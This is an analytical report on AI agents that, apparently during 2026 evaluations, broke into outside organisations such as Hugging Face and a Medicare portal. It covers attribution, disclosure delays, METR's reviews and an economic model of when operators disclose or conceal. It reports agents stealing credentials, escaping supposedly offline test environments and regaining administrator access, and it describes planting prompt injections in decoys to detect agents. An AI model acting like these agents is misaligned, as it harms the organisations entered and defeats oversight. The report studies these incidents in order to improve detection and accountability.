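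Finding out whether the visitor is an agent is harder. A defender can test for this with prompt injection, normally an attacker's technique, by planting an instruction in text that the decoy sends back, such as a request to run a harmless command. Most scripts would ignore the instruction, and a person would probably be suspicious, but a language model might comply. The defender can also time the response, because a person needs longer than a model to read a paragraph and act on it.

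False alarms are a problem here too, because agents are far rarer on the open internet than ordinary automated scanners. If 100 of a decoy's million visitors were agents, a test that caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest would produce about 100 false positives, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. The visitors it wrongly flagged might still be intruders of another kind.

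Real error rates are hard to estimate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that knowledge of how hostile agents behave was "almost entirely lacking". They want governments and philanthropists to fund research on honeypots designed for agents, and they want existing honeypot operators to start recording agents' activity. Any result would need regular updating, because attackers can instruct their agents to ignore text from the systems they enter.

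Decoys may help convince a laboratory's stray agent that it is in an exercise. Several Claude models treated genuine systems as part of an exercise, and a company full of fake accounts and implausibly easy passwords would look even more like one. A decoy should therefore trigger an alarm quickly and give access to nothing real, rather than keep the agent occupied for hours in the hope of learning more.

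### How two investigations became one

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know who was responsible or which model was involved. It thought the agents' framework resembled one made for security research, but could not tell whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Tracing the network addresses would have led to the relay on Modal, and so to another victim.

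On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from the Organization 1 account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), notes that finding the credentials was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

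Hugging Face then reported two further matches from its investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

None of the three clues would have been conclusive alone. Different intruders can find the same exposed credential, and OpenAI doesn't say how its agents had obtained the two that matched. The Organization 1 account belonged to someone whose password was public, so unrelated attackers could have used it. The hostname pointed most directly to OpenAI, but it could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim. Elastic does count OpenAI as a victim, since the agents attacked its systems too. But all three clues would be very unlikely to match if the attacks were unrelated. OpenAI's records could then confirm that its agents had sent the commands.

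OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first came across the hostname. If it was before July 20, Hugging Face had a strong clue but lacked the information to interpret it. The two companies had been in touch on July 17, but as supplier and customer, so they had no obvious reason to compare such evidence.

### Contact points and agent identifiers

Hugging Face's first notice gave an email address for security reports, but no hostnames or account names that another company could search for in its own logs. Leaving them out was sensible, because publishing them can warn an attacker or expose another victim. A private channel would avoid much of that risk. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about agents and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which model developers, cloud companies and others would share such details. If Hugging Face had submitted the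 hostname to such an exchange, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately.

An exchange would be even more useful against attackers who divide their work among several developers' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting malicious programming tasks between two models raised the success rate from 3 per cent, for the models used separately, to 43 per cent. Each developer would have seen only part of the work. But a hostile operator could submit false reports, or leave a rival's hostname in its files for investigators to find. Members would therefore have to treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof of who was responsible.

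Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose agent identifiers, beginning with critical infrastructure. An operator's system would attach a cryptographic credential to the agent's traffic. The receiving organisation could verify who had issued the credential and log it with each request. If the agent then misbehaved, the organisation could tell from its logs whose agent it was and use a register to find a contact able to stop it.

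A hostile operator would leave the identifier off, steal one or obtain one through a front company. Leaving it off would look suspicious only if nearly all legitimate agents carried one, and even then the attacker could pose as a person using a web browser. An operator of critical infrastructure might refuse automated requests that lack an identifier, but most public websites couldn't do this without also shutting out ordinary users. A hijacked agent would carry a valid identifier, but it would point to the hijacker's victim.

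Identifiers would also have failed in many of the laboratory accidents. Anthropic and Irregular believed their test machines were offline, so they would have seen no need to label outgoing traffic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through a relay, which would probably have removed any label or replaced it with someone else's.

Identifiers would work best when an honest operator deliberately puts an agent online through a channel the operator controls, as OpenAI appears to have done with the agent that entered the Medicare portal. If that agent had carried an identifier, Services Australia could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI in June, provided that the portal recorded the identifier and somebody noticed the unusual requests.

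## Who told whom, and when

Services Australia had no identifier to trace, so it did not know whose agent had entered its portal until OpenAI, which had known since August, told it on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion.

Most organisations that a stray agent entered couldn't replace a stolen password or close a security gap until the agent's operator told them about the intrusion. The table gives the dates for the main accidental cases, all in 2026. "Unknown" means that the statements and reports discussed here don't establish the date.

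| Case and operator | First access | Operator knew | Affected organisation told | Made public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 20 | July 20, having already found the intrusion itself | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Three cases disclosed in July (Anthropic) | April for the earliest | July 23–24 | July 27 for two, later for the third | July 30 | Anthropic |
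| Opus 4.6 case (Anthropic) | January | August | Unknown, but by September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Test at Irregular (OpenAI) | Unknown | July 29 | Unknown, but by August 4 | August 4 | Irregular |
| Test at Irregular (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | Unknown |
| Gemini test at Irregular (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Wall Street Journal |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August | September 10 | Unknown, but after September 10 | OpenAI |
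| Indian organisations (several developers) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 15 | The developers, through CERT-In |

### Where the time went

Anthropic dates the earliest of the three cases it disclosed in July only to "April", so between 85 and 114 days passed before it had identified all three on July 24. It then took three days, including a weekend, to contact the affected organisations, and published on July 30 while still trying to reach one of them. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew of the intrusions, so faster notification would have helped these organisations very little. If Anthropic had searched its own transcripts earlier, it could have warned the first of them months sooner.

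In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the intrusion and then between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. Between the discovery and the report, anyone who found the flaw could apparently still have exploited it. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what its agent had done.

An organisation can warn others before it has all the facts. Hugging Face published its notice three days after shutting the intruder out. At that point it didn't know who had attacked it and was still assessing whether customers' data was involved, but it could already advise users to replace their access tokens.

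By OpenAI's own account, it found evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20 and told Hugging Face the same day. If so, OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion but didn't withhold what it knew. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the attack. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for the July 20 date, and its accounts differ by a day on when it first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The timeline it presented at the Black Hat security conference, as Willison relays it, gives July 16, while its later technical report gives July 17.

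Anthropic's January case took the longest to find, between 182 and 242 days. Anthropic published it on September 9, in an assessment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. CERT-In advises keeping logs for at least 180 days, according to NDTV, but that minimum would have been slightly too short here.

Google's confirmation came about four months after Gemini's test, but the table doesn't show whether Google was slow to find the intrusions or slow to make them public. The Indian cases have no dates before the advisory. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the AI companies came forward voluntarily. CERT-In now asks developers to promptly notify both the agency and the affected organisation. Telling both seems sensible, since a national agency may be able to reach a business that doesn't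 answer a foreign AI company, and contacting the business directly saves time when it does answer.

### How one discovery led to the next

Many of the summer's disclosures followed from Hugging Face's notice of July 16, which gave OpenAI an incident to compare with its own findings. OpenAI's statement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to start searching its transcripts two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on July 27, and on July 29 Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case in its tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published that case on August 4, and Meta confirmed one the next day.

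If Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion privately, Anthropic would have had no such prompt, and the opening in Irregular's environment might have lasted even longer. A private message protects the organisation that receives it, while public disclosure also lets other operators know what to look for in their own records.

An operator can also be slow to notify the developer of the model it is running. AISI contained its agents' activity on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI, which developed one of the models involved, until August 3. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on notification and escalation for outside tests.

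Irregular was the only company that could know how far its fault had spread, and it said very little. On August 7 Martin reported having asked Irregular whether the three laboratories then known were the only clients with the problem. A spokesperson replied that the company's investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but declined to explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed intrusions. The difference matters to a business whose passwords an agent has copied, because closing the connection at Irregular does not replace those passwords.

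At least one more client did have the problem. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, more than two months before Martin's report. Irregular may not have known this in early August, but it could have said, without naming clients, how many had used the environment and how many it had finished checking. METR, which also runs evaluations, volunteered the result of its initial scan at the end of August and promised a more detailed update.

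Public statements cover only a small part of what operators tell people privately. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's report on an Australian inquiry, where the company appeared at a hearing on October 6. Far fewer appear in the company's public accounts, though many of the 100 may have experienced nothing worse than unwanted traffic. The table contains only cases that somebody chose or was pressured to publish, so its delays may not be typical of unpublished cases.

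### What the companies published

OpenAI's technical report names Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal but not the platform it calls "Organization 1". Anthropic names Irregular and PyPI but none of the organisations its models entered. The Indian Express notes that CERT-In's advisory identifies neither the affected organisations nor the developers and models involved.

Withholding a business's name can protect it while it repairs its systems, but it also leaves its customers uninformed. In Anthropic's most serious case, the agents downloaded every user's email address from one company. Those users can't find out from Anthropic that they were affected, so they depend on the company to tell them.

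A notice can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In its July update about the four accounts that its agents had entered on other services, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used a few more during other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying "service owners". The service owner is the host, but the exposed password belongs to one of the host's customers, who may go on using it unless the host passes the message on.

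The companies also differed in how much outsiders could check. OpenAI published a timeline of its agents' actions, often to the minute, and let METR's team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic gave less technical detail about the intrusions but released one full, lightly redacted transcript, of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI. Readers can use it to test Anthropic's interpretation of the run against what the agent wrote and did. They can do this for only one of seven runs, though it is the one Anthropic found most worrying. Anthropic said in July that it couldn't release more yet without endangering the affected organisations.

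Anthropic was unusually specific about the scope of its review, giving the size of both its searches and explaining how the first had missed the fourth case. OpenAI said in late July only that its review "to date" had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. Readers could not judge how reassuring that was without knowing how much OpenAI had searched by then. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in August.

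Both companies had to revise their first statements. Anthropic published a week after it began looking, and later corrected its date for the earliest intrusion and withdrew its explanation of the models' behaviour. It attributes both errors to its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI first described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", but said a week later that the model was a research prototype never intended for release.

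In the same update, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to its package server on July 19. The two statements are compatible, because the first covered only Hugging Face and these agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but a reader of the July update would not have guessed that the second attack had happened.

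Most of these corrections concerned explanations and reassurances. An affected business needs to know at once that an agent has its passwords, but can wait for an explanation of why the agent took them. Companies could therefore publish the bare facts early and hold back their interpretation until they have tested it.

Critics wanted OpenAI to disclose more, and sooner. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack, while OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on July 27. OpenAI's update the next day had seven bullet points, and it published its full report on August 26, 36 days after its first statement. Five weeks isn't long for an investigation of that size, but for much of that time the public learned more about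 OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face, which they had attacked, than from OpenAI.

### Telling the software maker

OpenAI could follow an established procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for flaws in other companies' software. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the details once users can install it. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't delay the fix indefinitely. Keeping the details secret protects everyone else who runs the software, since publishing them before a fix exists would mostly help attackers.

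OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog on July 6. On July 21, it publicly mentioned another flaw without naming the product, and said it was working with the vendor on a fix. It named Artifactory on July 28. The same day, Willison (2026) linked to JFrog's release notes, which already listed the flaws OpenAI had found. Companies running their own copies of Artifactory could therefore install the fixed version at about the time they learned they needed it, which is the aim of coordinated disclosure.

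None of this warned Hugging Face. OpenAI's report to JFrog came five days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and even a later report would have described only how JFrog's software had failed, not where the agents had gone afterwards. A software maker needs a description of the flaw, but an affected organisation needs to know when the agent entered, which credentials it used, what it read or changed, and whether it left anything behind.

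The case for secrecy also weakens when the recipient is a victim. Keeping a software flaw private for a few weeks protects the software's users. If an operator waits that long to tell a victim about an intrusion, the stolen credentials keep working and the delay protects nobody except perhaps the operator. An operator can therefore follow the disclosure procedure perfectly without telling any of the affected organisations.

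Sometimes one report both discloses a flaw and notifies the victim. Services Australia ran the flawed portal and was also the victim, so OpenAI's report let it repair the server and look for signs of the intrusion. In many other cases there was no software maker to tell. The agents in the Indian cases, for example, mostly used exposed credentials and badly chosen settings, which only the affected organisation can fix.

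### Six days at OpenAI

An affected organisation can check an operator's account only where its own logs cover the same events. An outside investigator with access to the operator's records can check much more, which is why METR's work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack matters. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment for the assessment.

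The team looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. Its narrow terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The team did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and was not responsible for confirming the report's claims.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the investigation to cover only that week. This is the strongest reason not to treat the investigation as a check on OpenAI, because a company that chooses the period also chooses which of its actions are examined. The week excluded the first warnings in May, the alert on July 19 and the contact with Hugging Face the next day. Apart from the dates that Hugging Face can confirm, the public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

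OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. In return, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention. METR reported no such removals. OpenAI's comments on the draft also led the investigators to correct it and change some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. That kind of influence is harder for a reader to judge than a redaction, because no notice shows where the wording was softened.

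However, the report's explanation of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face differed from OpenAI's earlier one, and its figures for the number of agents involved were new. The investigators called their answers to the questions in scope preliminary and noted that OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so the company's understanding kept changing while they were there. Their findings are good evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but they include hardly any evidence about how OpenAI handled the incident.

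METR had already proposed a more thorough process. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. A full investigation would establish what the agents did and under what conditions, look for the cause in their training, and determine whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

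This requires much deeper access. Investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, a developer would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial investigations to give the public basic facts.

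The work at OpenAI was close to one of those shorter investigations. It left OpenAI to explain what in training caused the behaviour, and no one has yet tested that explanation independently. METR has some interest in its own proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate to carry out the longer investigations. But only someone with access to the models and training data can settle the cause, and at present only the developer has that access.

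### The review of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic said on July 30 that it was discussing an outside review of its cases with METR, and by September 9 the two had signed an agreement. The agreement covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As written, the agreement lets METR examine much more than it could at OpenAI.

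Its value will also depend on what METR may publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports researchers' concerns that laboratories can shape outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR could publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of its models' architecture.

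Such terms had different effects in two other METR reviews of Anthropic, neither of which concerned the intrusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older and stricter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

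| Subject of METR's review | What METR could use | Company's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (August 26) | Over a thousand transcripts, six days on site | Redact non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
| Anthropic's risk report (October 20) | Only the internal version of the report | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording and method |
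| AI research at Anthropic (November 5) | Extensive internal access over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's four intrusions (pending) | Transcripts and staff, for at least eight weeks | Limited redactions, no prior approval | No report found by November 8 |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review of a finished risk report, although it could have vetoed the whole review. It removed a great deal in November, when it had only a right to redact, probably because the subject was different. Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, and a review of a finished risk report contains less of that. METR could still publish its main conclusions in November, along with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore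 know how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the reasoning.

An account of the intrusions should contain fewer secrets useful to a competitor. The exceptions for customer data and privileged information could matter more, because lawyers often oversee the response to a security incident. At OpenAI, for example, outside counsel took part and retained experts such as CrowdStrike. If Anthropic applied the exception for privileged material broadly, the exception could cover much of the evidence of when its staff first knew of an intrusion.

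If the eight weeks had begun on September 9, they would have ended on November 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* described the November report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, and no findings from that investigation seem to have appeared by then. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, so the wait is not a sign of obstruction. Until METR reports, outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of its models' behaviour only against the one transcript Anthropic has released.

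## Why operators disclose or stay silent

An operator that discovers an intrusion the affected organisation has missed can often decide whether anyone else hears of it. A simple model shows what a purely self-interested operator would do.

Let D be the cost of disclosing, such as lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. Let q be the chance that the event will emerge anyway, and P the added penalty if it emerges after the operator has concealed it. Disclosure costs D for certain. Silence costs D + P with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is q(D + P). The operator discloses when that exceeds D, which means when

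q > D / (D + P).

With D = 10 and P = 30, in any unit of money, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, silence costs 4 on average, so the operator keeps quiet. If q is 50 per cent, silence costs 20 and the operator discloses.

The operator's calculation leaves out the affected organisation's losses. Suppose stolen passwords will cost that organisation 100 unless somebody warns it. The threshold is still 25 per cent, and an operator with a q of 10 per cent saves 6 by staying silent while the affected organisation loses 100. That loss affects the decision only if the operator bears some of it, whether through a court, a regulator or its own conscience.

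The model treats disclosure as one act, although an operator can also notify the affected organisation privately. Private notification usually harms the operator less than a public statement, but it raises q because the operator can't control whom the organisation tells.

### What makes discovery likely

q is lower when the affected organisation has noticed nothing, or has seen an intruder but can't trace it. Other people can still raise q. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the affected organisation traces the agent, a 10 per cent chance that a rival's disclosure exposes the same fault, a 10 per cent chance that a shared contractor reveals it, and a 5 per cent chance that a journalist or a member of staff does. None of these reaches the threshold alone, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to discovery is about 27 per cent.

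Operators' risks of exposure are rarely independent. One company's disclosure can make exposure more likely for every operator with a similar secret, as probably happened in the summer of 2026. Outside researchers can also uncover incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, cites an independent laboratory's finding that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March.

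Applying the model to real companies involves interpretation, because a company's conduct can fit the model even if nobody there did the calculation. In the Hugging Face case, q was already high when OpenAI identified its agents, because Hugging Face had published a notice and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI. A selfish operator and a conscientious one would both have disclosed, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of its motives.

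The Medicare case fits the model less well. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, yet OpenAI reported it. OpenAI may have thought it was the right thing to do. It had also publicly promised in July to notify the owners of services its agents had entered, so concealment would have broken that promise, which would raise P.

Anthropic's July disclosure can be read in similar ways. At least two of the affected organisations had apparently noticed nothing, which lowered the chance of exposure (q). But Irregular also worked for three other laboratories, and any of them might have revealed the shared fault. A company that presents itself as careful about safety would probably also face a larger penalty (P) if it were caught concealing an incident. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper report, as a self-interested operator might, but it may not have known of the intrusions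 for most of the time before the report.

Outsiders know even less about D and P. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse.

### Why silence is hard to read

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why, in theory, a company may end up disclosing even bad news, because outsiders can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose everyone knows that four laboratories have searched their logs and found 0, 2, 4 and 6 intrusions, but outsiders don't know which laboratory found which number. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume the average, 3, for each. The laboratories with 0 and 2 can improve their reputations by publishing. Outsiders then assume an average of 5 for the remaining two, so the laboratory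 with 4 publishes as well. Outsiders can then infer that the last laboratory found 6, even if it stays silent.

This process, called unravelling, happens only if disclosure is free and truthful and outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out two well-known models in which one of these conditions fails.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure itself harms whoever discloses. Suppose four laboratories have had 0, 2, 4 and 6 intrusions, and publishing does a laboratory as much harm as 2.5 extra intrusions would. If all four stay silent, outsiders assume that each has had the average number, 3. The laboratory with none therefore publishes, because the equivalent of 2.5 intrusions is better than an assumed 3. The average for the other three is 4, but the laboratory with 2 would bear the equivalent of 4.5 by publishing,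 so it stays silent and outsiders cannot distinguish it from the laboratory with 6.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not harm the company's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because outsiders can't tell whether they have any news. If most silent companies probably have no news, investors will punish silence only lightly, and a company with bad news can hide by staying silent.

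Both conditions seem common among AI operators. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, and outsiders rarely know which transcripts a company has searched. A company that publishes the scope of its search, as Anthropic did, can no longer claim ignorance, so outsiders can infer more from its later silence. Irregular's refusal in August to say whether other clients had the problem left outsiders in the position Dye describes. Irregular was still investigating and may have owed its clients confidentiality, so its refusal doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

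### The incentive not to search

Because outsiders can't easily tell ignorance from concealment, an operator may prefer to remain ignorant. Let r be the chance that its unread logs contain evidence of an intrusion. If it never reads them and the intrusion emerges, it incurs D but not P, because it did not knowingly conceal anything. The expected cost of not looking is therefore rqD.

If the operator looks, it pays for the search and then, with probability r, faces the original choice between D and q(D + P). Both are at least qD, so an operator that cares only about these costs will never search.

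With D and P as before, r = 20 per cent and q = 10 per cent, the average cost is 0.2 for not searching, 0.8 for searching and then staying silent, and 2 for searching and then disclosing. The last two figures exclude the cost of the search. The incentive not to search is strongest for an operator that expects to disclose what it finds.

A penalty for failing to search can help here, but a heavier penalty for concealment doesn't, because an operator that hasn't searched does not pay for concealment. Suppose the operator pays an extra 30 if an intrusion emerges that a reasonable search would have found, and q is 50 per cent. Not searching now costs 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4, while searching and disclosing costs 2 plus the cost of the search, so the operator will search if the search costs less than 2.

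The model leaves out the main practical reason to search, which is that an operator can't repair a fault it doesn't know about. A second intrusion through the same opening may cause far greater losses than the first. But the benefit of preventing one is uncertain and comes later, while a claimant can use the evidence from a search immediately.

Ordinary cybersecurity provides some evidence for this incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that fear of liability makes companies prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident and bury forensic findings that might prove negligence. Declining to investigate is different from burying a finding, but it avoids the same evidence.

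No public evidence shows that an AI laboratory deliberately avoided searching its logs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed enormous numbers of old runs after July. OpenAI's first disclosure may have made it harder for everyone else to excuse ignorance. Lemieux and Abouzeid use the criminological term "dark figure" for offences that never reach the records, which includes any intrusion in logs that nobody has searched.

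### What companies did about ordinary breaches

The best figures on concealment come from older attacks on listed companies. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 incidents at 156 US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known of it for at least two days without disclosing it, and as disclosed if the company announced it before or when an outsider found it. Most of the rest were attacks that companies had called immaterial.

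| | Disclosed | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share price, three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall in share price, one month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The gap between 0.72 and 3.56 per cent overstates the penalty for concealment because the withheld attacks were worse to begin with, as the companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity also indicated. This fits the decision model if D grows with the severity of an incident and P does not. If D rises from 10 to 30 while P stays at 30, the risk of exposure above which the operator will disclose rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

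Amir and colleagues also used Dye's theory to estimate when managers disclose. They assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers would disclose. That largest loss is then twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing it by the average withheld loss, 3.56 per cent, gives about 40 per cent. By this estimate, managers disclose once investors think there is about a 40 per cent chance that the company is hiding an attack. This threshold measures investors' suspicion, so it can't be compared directly with the 25 per cent threshold for q.

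The 40 per cent estimate depends heavily on withheld attacks that were later discovered, because nobody can measure the others. If investors were also punishing the concealment, the 3.56 per cent figure overstates the damage from the attacks, and the 40 per cent estimate is too low.

In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the three researchers say they suspect that companies which call an attack immaterial are often trying to avoid litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. The paper adds that lawsuits also follow when withheld attacks come to light, so concealment doesn't necessarily increase the legal bill. If that is right, P can be small. With D = 10 and P = 2, an operator would stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 83 per cent.

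In one study, companies that concealed attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker governance. By analogy, a famous laboratory under constant scrutiny should be more likely to disclose than a little-known testing firm. The analogy is loose because the companies in the study were victims, while a laboratory whose agent breaks into another business is the intruder.

The lasting cost of disclosure is uncertain too. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that the market reacted only briefly to a company's first publicly disclosed hack, but that attacks affected company policies for up to five years. A brief fall in the share price may therefore understate D.

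The Google+ case suggests how large P can be. Google discovered in March 2018 that its social network had exposed users' data, but did not disclose this at the time. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $50 billion in market value after the disclosure, according to Carrier Management (2022), though some of that loss was a reaction to the exposure itself rather than to its concealment. An appeals court later found a "strong inference" that Alphabet's leaders had known of the problem and intentionally concealed it from investors, and let a shareholder lawsuit proceed.

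### Uber's hidden breach

The best-documented case of concealment shows that the person who decides to stay silent may not face the same consequences as the company. In 2014, a hacker used a key left in public code to reach data about Uber's drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating the company's security. In October 2016, other hackers found similar keys in Uber's private code repository. They downloaded the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025).

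Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had recently testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data. The new breach showed that some of it was unencrypted. Sullivan and some of the staff did not tell the FTC. They tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research.

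The breach stayed secret for more than a year. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. In the model, this change of management raised q.

Uber paid $148 million to settle with the 50 US states over a breach that affected 57 million users, and avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*. The FTC also withdrew its acceptance of an earlier settlement and imposed further reporting obligations. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme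 Court declined to hear his appeal on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan concealed a felony during a federal investigation, and Uber admitted that it had a duty to inform the FTC, so the case doesn't establish that silence about a breach is always a crime. But the Ninth Circuit also held that Uber could not make the hackers' access lawful by authorising it afterwards. By the same reasoning, if someone deliberately broke into a company's systems, the company could not turn the intrusion into an authorised test by signing a contract later.

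Uber had to trust two hackers to keep quiet. An operator hiding an agent's intrusion doesn't face that risk from the agent, which can't contact anyone after its run has ended. But the agent's transcript may remain on the operator's servers for years, where a new manager or an outside reviewer can find it.

### Disclosure as advertising

A company may also benefit from disclosing an incident. Customers may be more willing to believe its later assurances if they heard about the incident from the company itself. Disclosure can also help other operators find the same fault in their own systems, although most of that benefit goes to them and to the organisations they might have harmed. A company that publishes early can also influence the rules that follow. Anthropic, for example, published its own standards for outside testing and asked its testers to adopt them.

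Critics such as Jones suspect that operators disclose because it helps to sell the product. In the decision model, this benefit reduces D, the net cost of disclosure. If publicity is worth 4, D falls from 10 to 6 and the threshold falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. If publicity is worth more than 10, the operator gains by disclosing even when nobody would otherwise have found out.

Some of what companies have said does sound like advertising. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models were now capable "in so many dimensions" that people could lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This explanation for the failure to foresee the attack also praises the product.

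The charge is less convincing as an explanation for the disclosures themselves. Irregular's spokesperson stressed to Martin that its incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", and Anthropic's agents mostly got in through weak passwords and open services. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had detected agents misusing a server and let the run continue, which a company mainly interested in selling its models would have left out.

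The desire for publicity could skew which incidents operators disclose. An operator has more to gain from describing an agent's ingenious escape than from admitting that its agent used a password it found in a file to copy customer records, even though the affected customers need to be warned.

### Changing the sum

Research on AI incident reporting has so far produced more proposals than measurements, and nobody seems to have estimated how often AI companies choose not to disclose incidents. The model can at least show how each proposal is meant to work.

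Suppose ten employees know about an intrusion, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. Then q is about 18 per cent, and an operator with D = 10 and P = 30 stays silent. The sizes of the changes in the table are invented.

| Remedy | Assumed change | Threshold | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25% | 18% | Silence |
| Protected reporting | D falls to 5 | 14% | 18% | Disclosure |
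| Confidential sharing | D falls to 2 | 6% | 18% | Disclosure to other laboratories |
| Whistleblower protection | Each employee's chance rises to 5% | 25% | 40% | Disclosure |
| Penalty for delay | P rises to 60 | 14% | 18% | Disclosure |

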